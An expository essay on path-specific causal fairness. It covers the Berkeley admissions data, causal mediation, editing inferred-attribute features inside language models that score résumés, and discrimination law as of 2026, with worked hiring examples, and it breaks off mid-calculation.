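# Path-specific causal fairness through edits to a model's internal features

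## Paths of influence and edits inside a model

Path-specific causal fairness is a standard for judging decisions about people. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision should not improperly depend. It can affect a decision by several routes at once, and the standard permits some and forbids others. For example, an employer might accept that one group scores lower on average because its members have fewer years of experience, but refuse to let a score change because of a first name. Researchers first developed the idea for statistical records and fairly simple prediction models. Language models now score résumés too, and anyone with access to a model's internals can change the numbers it computes while it runs. This may make it possible to block a forbidden route inside the model and leave a permitted one alone.

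### The Berkeley admissions case

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. If sex and admission had been unrelated, it would have admitted about 277 more women.

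Departments make these decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible, but found few. Of the 85 they could test, four showed a statistically significant shortfall of women (26 women in all) and six showed a shortfall of men (64 in all). The gap arose from where people had applied. Women made up almost two-thirds of applicants to English and 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be hard to get into. Given each department's admission rate, Berkeley had admitted about 60 more women than expected.

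Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men | Female applicants | Male applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
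| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

The overall admission rate is 15 points higher for men, but women have the higher rate in four of the six departments. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

A gap of this kind can appear even when every department admits men and women at the same rate. Bickel and colleagues illustrate this with two invented departments. "Machismatics" admits half of its 400 male and half of its 200 female applicants, and "social warfare" admits a third of its 150 men and a third of its 450 women. Together they admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

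### Causal graphs, mediators and proxies

A causal graph makes the structure of the case explicit. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause to whatever it directly affects. A causal path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. Berkeley has two causal paths from sex to admission:

- sex → department → admission
- sex → admission

Department choice is a mediator because sex affects it and it affects admission. The direct arrow represents the possibility that a department treats a man and a woman differently even though they are alike in everything else in the graph. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Oneto and Chiappa, 2020) uses a fuller version of the graph with a second mediator, qualifications, which gives sex a third path to admission.

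Berkeley's overall admission rates mix the direct path from sex to admission with the path through department choice, while the rates within each department isolate the direct path, as *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) points out. The within-department comparison works only if the causal graph is right. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) allow for an unobserved common cause of department choice and admission, such as an applicant's technical skills. Men and women who choose the same department may then differ in skill, so comparing them no longer isolates the direct effect of sex. If such a cause is possible, the data are consistent with no direct effect but cannot establish it, and Bhadane and colleagues call the fairness of the admissions "undecidable".

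A causal arrow describes what would happen under an intervention. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes an intervention as overriding whatever normally determines a variable, fixing the variable at a chosen value, and letting everything downstream change accordingly. Analysts of admissions records can't intervene on the applicants of 1973, so they have to infer the result from data and assumptions. In a neural network, researchers can carry out the intervention, at least on the network's own variables.

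A proxy is a variable that matters to a decision mainly because it signals the attribute. A home address can reveal a person's race with fairly high accuracy, as Loftus and colleagues note, so a system that never receives race as an input can still depend on it. In a graph, a proxy may occupy the same position as a mediator such as work experience, since sex affects first names just as it affects careers. Unlike a first name, though, years of experience bear on how well someone will do the job, which is why they affect the decision.

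Yu, Park and Moon (2026) apply this split in *PopResume* to language models that score résumés. They treat work experience and education as job-relevant mediators and name and address as proxies, then estimate how much of a group difference in scores runs through each set. This classification is their own, and they say that it depends on the legal and social context and that others are possible.

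### Blocking all of the influence, or some of it

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, forbids every path from the attribute to the decision. Under this definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the attribute been different and the person's other characteristics changed as a result. Bhadane and colleagues show that in the Berkeley graph this implies equal overall admission rates for men and women. The departments of machismatics and social warfare would together fail this test, although neither treats men and women differently.

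Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that the definition is too strict, since in their view the effect of sex through department choice is not unfair. To compute a fair decision, they set the attribute to a baseline value (male, in their Berkeley example) along the unfair paths and leave it at its actual value along the others. In a linear model, this means subtracting the unfair part of the effect from the prediction and keeping all other information about the person. A path is legitimate if it is permitted under the chosen standard and illegitimate if it is forbidden.

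Loftus and colleagues are less comfortable with the Berkeley verdict. Applicants choose their departments under social pressures they did not choose, and Bickel and colleagues themselves wrote that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Someone who takes that seriously may count the path through department choice as illegitimate too. The graph can represent either view, but it doesn't determine which is right.

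The stricter goal remains in use for neural networks. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) edits a network's internal numbers and aims for predictions that do not vary with the attribute at all. A score of zero on its fairness measure means that the predictions do not vary. It builds the comparison cases in two ways. One flips only the attribute, so mediators keep their old values. In the other, a language model also revises whatever the attribute would plausibly have changed. Only the second kind of case can show influence that travels through a mediator, so the choice of comparison determines which paths a test covers.

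### Features, and how to change them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each token position. Later layers use the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for a résumé.

A feature is something in a model's activations that tracks a concept. It may be a direction in activation space, a subspace, or a single unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that represents activations using a few active units out of many, and these units are often interpretable. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to find a direction, which is to run the model on one set of prompts that express the concept and another set that do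 not, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other. This method requires choosing the concept beforehand. The SAE units in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, were learned without choosing concepts first. The researchers then changed these units during a run to check that they had the expected effect on the model's behaviour.

Changing activations while a model runs is called steering. The simplest form adds a multiple of a direction to the activation at one layer, and the remaining layers process the altered vector, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains. Steering leaves the model's weights, the parameters it acquired in training, unchanged. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) stress that this makes the change easy to undo, unlike retraining, and they class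 steering as a causal intervention in the sense used in causal graphs. They also concede that concepts may correspond to directions only approximately, or only in some layers and models. Their argument requires only that the approximation hold often enough for edits to have predictable effects.

Researchers can treat a component of a model as a mediator by taking its activation from one run, inserting it into another run, and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this swap as a practical application of causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that separates direct effects from effects through a mediator.

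Edits of this kind can change hiring decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), language models made yes-or-no hiring decisions about candidates whose names signalled gender and race. The researchers found a direction that tracks how much expertise a model attributes to a person, and pushing activations along it noticeably changed the hiring rates of all the models they tested. But an employer may well want to consider expertise, so the result leaves open whether a feature edit can remove an illegitimate path.

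The obvious target for that purpose is the inferred-attribute feature, which represents the protected attribute a model has inferred for a person. Two kinds of edit to this feature come up repeatedly.

A symmetric edit sets a feature to the same value for everyone, regardless of group. After this edit to the inferred-attribute feature, later layers receive the same group signal from it for every applicant.

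A directional edit shifts a feature towards one group's side, either for everyone or for one group only. Applicants who started with different values can still differ afterwards.

### A hiring example

Suppose a model scores job applicants from two groups. Applicants in group 0 average 6 years of experience and those in group 1 average 4. The résumé does not state the group, but the model infers it from the name and stores it as a feature g, equal to 0 or 1. The score is

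score = 40 + 5 × experience − 8g.

The group averages then break down as follows:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 × average experience | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| −8g | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| Average score | 70 | 52 | 18 |

Ten points of the 18-point gap come through experience, and 8 come through the inferred group. The same 8-point difference appears in any matched pair, two inputs that differ only in the signal of the protected attribute. For example, two résumés with 6 years of experience and different names score 70 and 62.

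If experience is a legitimate mediator, the task is to keep the 10 points of the gap that come through experience and remove the other 8. Setting g to 0 for everyone does this, leaving group averages of 70 and 60 and equal scores within each matched pair. Adding 18 points to every group 1 score would close the whole gap, with both groups averaging 70, but a group 1 applicant with 6 years of experience would then score 80, while an equally experienced group 0 applicant would score 70.

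The example is based on real behaviour, but its numbers are made up. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave language models versions of the same résumé with identical work history, education and skills. One test, on 300 résumés, also held the descriptive wording fixed. A male name, honorific and pronouns raised the estimated salary in three of four models when the prompt cast the models as ordinary recruiters, and in one of four when it cast them as senior experts. So the penalty attached to g is plausible for some models and prompts and absent for others.

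Its sign can also be reversed. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on profiles that stated the candidate's demographics. Models given the usual instruction-following training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Group 1 in the example therefore stands for whichever group the model disadvantages.

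The more serious simplification is that the formula is additive. A year of experience adds 5 points in either group, and g enters once, at the end. Wang and colleagues found that models score the same qualifications differently depending on the group, giving female and Black candidates extra credit for work experience. In such a model, the value of a year depends on g, so the gap cannot be fully divided into separate parts for experience and the inferred group.

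In the example, an edit to g can remove the 8 points and keep the 10 because g is a single number with a known place in a known formula. It is unclear whether any internal edit can do the same in a real network, which has no such formula. The network may encode its estimate of the group in several layers and token positions at once, and the direction researchers find for that estimate may also carry information about experience.

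## Deciding which paths are legitimate

In the hiring example, experience was assumed to be a legitimate mediator, but no measurement of the model can settle whether it is. Suppose a perfect experiment on the model confirms that 10 points of the gap come through experience and 8 through the inferred group. Two people can accept both numbers and still disagree about the remedy because they disagree about what an employer owes its applicants. One would remove only the 8 points. The other would remove all 18 because she believes that group 1 has less experience as a result of earlier employers turning its members away.

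Some facts bear on the choice. If years of experience did not predict performance in this job, there would be little reason to permit that path. But to learn this, an employer would have to track how its hires perform, and it would still have to decide how large a gap a given amount of predictive value justifies. Loftus and colleagues call the usual verdict on Berkeley's department path "a judgement call".

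### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, build this judgement into the causal graph by having the analyst label some of the variables that the protected attribute affects. A variable, such as department choice at Berkeley, is resolving if the analyst accepts its dependence on the attribute as non-discriminatory. A proxy is a variable that the analyst thinks should not affect the prediction.

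Many variables get no label, so the analyst also needs a default. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two. From the "skeptic viewpoint", every path from the attribute to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. From the "benevolent viewpoint", every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. For a résumé, the results might look like this:

| Path runs through | Label | Skeptic viewpoint | Benevolent viewpoint |
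|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | Resolving | Permitted | Permitted |
| First name | Proxy | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hobbies | None | Forbidden | Permitted |
| First name, then work experience | Proxy, then resolving | Permitted | Forbidden |

The last row describes applicants who have less experience because past employers reacted badly to their names. The benevolent viewpoint is stricter in this case.

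Deleting the name from the résumé would not close that path. Kilbertus and colleagues define a predictor as free of proxy discrimination if forcing the proxy to take any value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

P(score | do(name = p)) = P(score | do(name = p′)) for all p and p′

Here do(name = p) means setting the name to p by intervention. Suppose a name that signals group 1 reduces a person's experience by half a year, and each year of experience is worth 5 points. The name then lowers the person's score by 2.5 points even if it is not an input to the scorer. In a linear model, the condition holds only if the scorer takes the name as an input and adds 2.5 points back.

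Even after an analyst has decided which paths are legitimate, records of past decisions may not reveal whether a forbidden path is active. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of attribute, features, outcome and prediction can determine this in general. Two causal graphs can generate identical data even though only one contains a forbidden path. The proof relies on variables that look independent in the data although the graph connects them. Statisticians often assume this does not happen, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that it arises naturally when people design predictors. Researchers who can intervene on a network can get around this problem, but they still have to decide which paths are legitimate.

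### Business necessity and redlining

The labels in recent work on language models come largely from American discrimination law. Business necessity is an employer's defence that a selection criterion is job-related and needed by the business, even though it disadvantages one group. Redlining originally meant refusing loans to people in particular neighbourhoods, many of them Black. Yu and colleagues use the word for any path through a demographic proxy, and they sort résumé fields according to this legal distinction.

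*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) presents a method for generating text, such as invented applicant profiles, with selected causal effects removed. The user specifies which paths are legitimate by naming business-necessity variables, and the method permits any causal path that contains at least one of them. In the paper's example, an analyst names education. Sex may then affect salary through education, including by the longer route sex → education → employment → salary, but not directly or through employment alone.

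This freedom has a technical limit. Okanović and colleagues guarantee that the permitted effects are identifiable from data if the set of permitted variables is "backward closed", meaning that if it includes a variable, it also includes every direct cause of that variable that the protected attribute affects. An analyst who permits experience, and thinks first names affect experience, would therefore have to permit first names too or rely on stronger assumptions.

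The law usually applies to a practice as a whole, such as a test or a degree requirement, rather than to each causal path separately, and one practice can involve several paths.

### The law in December 2026

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more without adequate justification. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress added it to Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

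A disparate-impact case starts with a gap in outcomes. A common rule of thumb flags a group whose selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer with Berkeley's 1973 figures would narrowly fail this test, since 35% is less than four-fifths of 44%. The employer can then raise the business-necessity defence. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with a smaller gap.

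The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this doctrine. In an April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact provisions, including those in Title VII. The order's main argument is that the threat of liability pushes employers to consider race and racially balance their workforces.

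In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further, concluding that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets them. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, under the opinion aptitude tests and background checks would be presumed job-related, and liability would remain only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". Former equal-employment officials objected that this contradicts Title VII and Supreme Court precedent, as the law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

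The opinion does not, however, amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). A rejected applicant can still sue over a résumé-scoring model, although federal agencies are unlikely to help.

The change in lending is more definite because the agency rewrote its own regulation. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977, according to the NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test on April 22, 2026, and says on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002* that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The new rule took effect on July 21. Fair-housing groups and two companies had already sued in May, and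 briefing in that case runs until January 12, 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, filed in October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association. States including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

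The rollback mostly affects paths through mediators such as income or credit history. Lenders whose criteria work through these now face much less federal legal risk, whether or not a business need justifies the criteria. Turning someone down for being Black still breaks federal law. It is less clear how the law treats a model that infers race from a name and penalises the applicant for it without anyone intending this, because disparate treatment usually requires intent.

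The ban on disparate treatment protects majority and minority groups on the same terms. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said her employer had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. Some lower courts had required majority-group plaintiffs to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement.

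An edit that adds 18 points to every group 1 score in the hiring example would treat applicants differently by group, and a group 0 applicant could sue under the ordinary standard. The 1991 amendments to Title VII also forbid employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. It isn't clear whether a language model's résumé score counts as such a test, but I wouldn't expect a group-specific bonus to be legally safe.

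Britain has kept its version of disparate impact, which the Equality Act 2010 calls indirect discrimination. An employer must show that the criterion is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", so a tribunal weighs the employer's need against the harm to the group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority candidates had passed a promotion test at lower rates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that claimants did not have to explain the reason, so they can establish the disadvantage without identifying the path that produced it.

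### A university's name on a résumé

Some variables do not fit a single label. Howard University is historically Black, so its name on a résumé indicates something about both the applicant's training and race. If an analyst labels the name as resolving, the model can still use the racial signal, but labeling it as a proxy loses the information about training.

Suppose a model adds 7 points for the training it infers from the name and subtracts 3 for the race it infers. The name is worth 4 points overall. Deleting it would remove the penalty but leave the applicant 4 points worse off, while blocking only the racial inference would leave the applicant 3 points better off. This requires separate verdicts on two paths that start at the same variable:

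- university → inferred training → score
- university → inferred race → score

Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge each path individually, but they call this "tedious in practice" and think labels on variables cover most relevant cases. I think résumés contain enough mixed signals that judging each path individually is often necessary.

The path through training isn't automatically legitimate either. A model may raise a candidate's score for attending a famous university by far more than the training there improves anyone's work. Degree requirements also have a long history in disparate-impact law. *Griggs* concerned a high-school diploma requirement, and the law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281* still uses one to illustrate disparate impact. Even the order itself, which opposes disparate-impact liability, calls for guidance on giving people access to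 jobs whether or not they have a college education. A defensible standard would permit only the influence of training that the job needs, and would exclude the other things a model associates with a university.

### Sex and ancestry in medicine

The direct path from sex to the decision is usually the first one to forbid in hiring, but it may be worth keeping in medicine. About nine in ten people with lupus are women, so a model that set sex to "male" for everyone would badly underestimate women's risk of lupus.

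Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) train risk models for four diseases, including lupus, in *A Pipeline for Enabling Path-Specific Causal Fairness in Observational Health Data*. They let users choose which effects to reduce, guided by known disparities in each disease, rather than fixing a list of forbidden paths. A direct effect might reflect a clinician's bias in one disease and biology in another. Health records can also be misleading because they cover only the times when people sought care, and groups differ in their access to care and their trust in it.

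Race is harder to judge than sex because it can stand in for ancestry, living conditions and past treatment together. In kidney medicine, the two were judged differently. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and a widely used 2009 equation adjusted the estimate for both sex and race. The race adjustment raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%, which could delay a referral or a place on a transplant list. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that drops race and keeps sex. Where a genetic variant explains a difference in risk, doctors can sometimes test for the variant directly instead of using race as a rough guide to it.

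### Whether race can change on its own

Statements such as "this applicant would have scored higher if she had been White" assume that race can change while the rest of the person stays fixed. Several scholars deny that it can. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) that race is a social status, and that much of what an analyst would hold fixed is part of having that status. Race is therefore unlike a treatment in a drug trial, which a researcher can give to one of two otherwise identical people.

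Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop the point for causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). To draw an arrow from sex to department choice is to assume that sex is a separate thing that produces the choice, and that someone could alter the arrow without changing what sex means. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society. If they are right, the distinction between direct and mediated paths is confused, because some of the "mediators" are part of the attribute itself. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart reach the related conclusion that social categories often may not allow the kind of manipulation these counterfactuals require.

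Loftus and colleagues interpret the counterfactual more modestly, as a comparison between two hypothetical people who share the same background variables but differ in the attribute. They concede that the equations behind this comparison are mostly untestable, but defend them as a way to expose assumptions to criticism. I don't think this answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who would object to separating the attribute from the background in the first place.

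A better reply is to change the signal of race rather than race itself. Kilbertus and colleagues recommend this because interventions on race or gender are "notoriously difficult to conceptualize", while interventions on a name are much more manageable. A matched-pair audit measures how the employer or the model responds to perceived race, so its result is meaningful whatever race turns out to be. Editing an inferred-attribute feature is the same kind of intervention, but it changes what the model infers from the signal instead of the signal itself. This approach still requires some account of race, because someone has to decide which names signal it, and a name can also suggest age or class.

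The reply doesn't help with mediators, because an audit holds experience fixed and so can't show why experience differs between groups or whether a decision should reflect the difference. In mortgage lending, mediators may be the larger part of the problem. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, analysed 89,465 applications from New York State, where Black applicants' denial rate was 7.9 percentage points higher. About 77% of the gap, or 6 points, ran through financial mediators such as debt relative to income. The other 2 points were direct.

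The exact split is doubtful because the method compares applicants with equal finances, and unmeasured common causes can bias that comparison, as they can in the Berkeley data. Rajamanickam allows for such causes, including inherited wealth, which can affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. Even if the estimates are accepted, someone has to decide whether the 6 points are legitimate. Rajamanickam treats the financial variables as legitimate inputs shaped by historical inequality, and proposes upstream remedies such as wealth redistribution, underwriting reform and community investment. A lender could instead block those paths in its own model, but it would lose information about whether applicants can repay.

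## Writing the criterion as a measurable causal effect

An employer that permits the path through experience and forbids the path through the name needs a way to check whether a scorer complies. The usual way is to compare an applicant's score with the score the same applicant would have received if their group had been different along some paths only. Three equations describe the hiring example precisely enough to do this:

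M = 6 − 2A + U

g = A

Y = 40 + 5M − 8g

A is the applicant's group (0 or 1), M is years of experience, g is the group the model infers from the name, and Y is the score. U is everything else that affects years of experience. It averages zero in each group, and nobody observes it directly. The equations are structural, meaning that each describes the mechanism that produces one variable and still holds if someone intervenes on the others.

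Y(a) is the score a person would get if their group were a, and M(a) is the experience they would have. A nested counterfactual combines two groups. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the score of a person whom the model reads as group 1 but who has the experience they would have had in group 0. The averages are:

| | Experience as in group 0 | Experience as in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Read as group 0 | Y(0, M(0)) = 70 | Y(0, M(1)) = 60 |
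| Read as group 1 | Y(1, M(0)) = 62 | Y(1, M(1)) = 52 |

The 70 and the 52 are averages of real scores, but we have to calculate the 62 and the 60 from the equations because they describe situations that neither group is in.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that work for any structural equations, linear or not. With group 0 as the baseline and E for an average over people, they are:

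- Total effect: E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 52 − 70 = −18
- Natural direct effect: E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)] = 62 − 70 = −8
- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)] = 60 − 70 = −10

"Direct" here means "not through experience", so the direct effect includes the path through the name.

The direct effect corresponds to a legal test. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a US appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) match the change of race to the 1 in Y(1, M(0)) and the requirement that everything else stay the same to the M(0). Pearl notes that the indirect effect predicts the gap that would remain if employers had no way to learn an applicant's sex.

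These effects are called "natural" to distinguish them from controlled effects, which fix the mediator at one chosen value for everybody. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin. But it has a controlled direct effect if a doctor fixes the aspirin dose above zero. In the hiring example, both kinds of direct effect equal −8, because the penalty is the same at every level of experience.

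The direct and indirect effects above add up to the total effect because the example is linear. Nabi and Shpitser define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))], so their two effects always add up to the total. If a model gives a different weight to a year of experience in each group, the two definitions of the indirect effect give different values, and the split also depends on which group is the baseline.

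Under assumptions discussed below, analysts can compute the natural direct effect from ordinary records with the mediation formula:

direct effect = Σₘ (E[Y | A = 1, M = m] − E[Y | A = 0, M = m]) × P(M = m | A = 0)

The formula weights the gap between the groups at each level m of the mediator by how common that level is in the baseline group. For Berkeley's six largest departments, with men as the baseline, this gives a direct effect of about 7 points in favour of women. Most of it comes from department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men and received almost a third of the men's applications. With women as the baseline, the effect is about zero. Both figures depend on the assumption that department choice and admission have no hidden common cause, which Bhadane and colleagues question.

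### The standard fairness model

In real data, a protected attribute can also be associated with an outcome it does not cause. For instance, people's region of birth may predict both their race and the quality of their schools. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, cover such cases with a template called the standard fairness model. As *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains, the model has four kinds of variable: the attribute, the outcome, mediators, and other variables associated with the attribute but not caused by it. A group gap then has three parts: a direct effect, an indirect effect, and a spurious effect, which comes from the last kind of variable. Intervening on the attribute would leave the spurious effect unchanged.

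*Mind the Gap* (2024) connects this division to American law. It interprets disparate treatment doctrine as forbidding a direct effect, and disparate impact doctrine as one that can cover all three kinds of effect unless business necessity justifies them.

The template is too coarse for many résumés. Work experience and home address are both mediators, so a single indirect effect mixes a path the employer permits with one it forbids. Plečko and Bareinboim find the same problem with spurious effects in data on criminal defendants, where an analyst may use one confounder but not another. They conclude that business necessity often requires separate measurements for individual variables.

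### Effects along chosen paths

A path-specific effect provides that separation. The analyst chooses a set of paths π, gives the attribute its new value along those paths, and keeps it at the baseline value everywhere else:

effect along π = E[Y(1 along π, 0 elsewhere)] − E[Y(0)]

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) uses this quantity as its general measure of unfairness, with π as the set of unfair paths. In the hiring example, π contains only the path through the name and the inferred group, and the effect is −8.

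Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, give a case with two mediators. Sex affects how many children an applicant has (D) and how strong the applicant is (S), and both may affect hiring for a physically demanding job. Suppose the employer may consider strength, but neither sex itself nor the number of children. The forbidden effect for one applicant is then

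Y(1, D(1), S(0)) − Y(0, D(0), S(0))

The first term changes sex and the number of children together and leaves strength at its baseline. Holding the number of children constant would block the influence that passes through it. As Pearl puts it, the definition switches paths instead of fixing variables. Each equation receives the input values for the path in question.

### Limits on averages and limits for each person

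Two applicants from group 1 have 4 and 7 years of experience (so U = 0 and U = 3, respectively). The original model scores them 52 and 67. Three criteria would replace these scores differently.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every alternative group a′. Ŷ is the prediction, and X stands for the person's other recorded characteristics. Both sides concern a person with the same record, so the criterion applies to individuals. In group 0, the first applicant would have had 6 years of experience and scored 70, so the original model fails.

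Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor will pass if it uses only variables the attribute does not affect. In the example, U is the only such variable, and the scorer 70 + 5U gives the two applicants 70 and 85. This scorer rates people relative to the average of their own group, so an employer who regards experience as legitimate would reject it.

Leaving the attribute out of a model does not achieve this kind of fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others, so pricing by colour alone overcharges them. In a linear model, a regression on both colour and race separates aggressive driving from that group's preference for red and removes the overcharge.

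Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity, which requires both groups to have the same distribution of predictions. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that many causal models can fit the same data. For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity but ignores causal assumptions, someone can construct a causal model that fits the data and under which the predictor treats individuals unfairly. Silva seems right about individuals, because two groups can have identical distributions of predictions even if changing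 group would change every person's prediction.

Nabi and Shpitser instead fit a model to the data as well as possible while keeping the average effect along forbidden paths between two bounds. They tried this on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, treating prior convictions as a legitimate mediator and the direct path from race as forbidden. In the unconstrained model, changing race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Keeping that factor between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race from the model lowered it to 64.0%.

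In a linear model, requiring an average direct effect of exactly zero amounts to dropping the attribute and refitting. This can distort the legitimate path. Suppose the two groups are equally large and U has a variance of 3. Fitting the original scores to experience alone gives 31 + 6M. Each year of experience now adds 6 points instead of 5 because experience partly stands in for group. The groups' average scores are 67 and 55, so the gap through experience has grown from 10 points to 12.

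Nabi and Shpitser also argue that new applicants come from the unfair world, so some of their characteristics need adjusting before a prediction. Their method does this by averaging over the variables whose models appear in the constraint. With their simplest estimator, those variables would include experience, so both applicants would score 55. They consider some loss of information unavoidable, since using all of it "as effectively as possible" produces the discrimination. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) later proposed ways around some limitations of this procedure.

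Chikahara and colleagues point out that an average of zero can also hide large effects on individuals. If a name lowered the scores of half the applicants by 8 points and raised the scores of the other half by 8 points, the constraint would hold exactly.

Path-specific counterfactual fairness, Chiappa and Gillam's standard described earlier, applies to each person. The model uses each applicant's actual experience but not the inferred group, which gives scores of 60 and 75.

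| Criterion | What it limits | Score with 4 years | Score with 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Nothing | 52 | 67 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Effect on each person, all paths | 70 | 85 |
| Average path-specific constraint, with experience averaged out | Average effect, forbidden paths | 55 | 55 |
| Path-specific counterfactual fairness | Effect on each person, forbidden paths | 60 | 75 |

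### Correcting one applicant's prediction

For the path through the name, the individual correction is trivial: set g to 0. It takes more work when a forbidden mediator also contains useful information. Suppose the score included 6 points for each point of a former manager's rating R, and managers rated group 1 half a point too low:

R = 4 − 0.5A + V

V is the part of the rating that does not depend on group. For a group 1 applicant with a rating of 4, the method of Chiappa and Gillam has three steps:

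1. Infer the unobserved factor. A typical group 1 applicant has a rating of 3.5, so V = 4 − 3.5 = 0.5.
2. Recompute the variables on forbidden paths at the baseline value. With A = 0 and the same V, the rating is 4.5.
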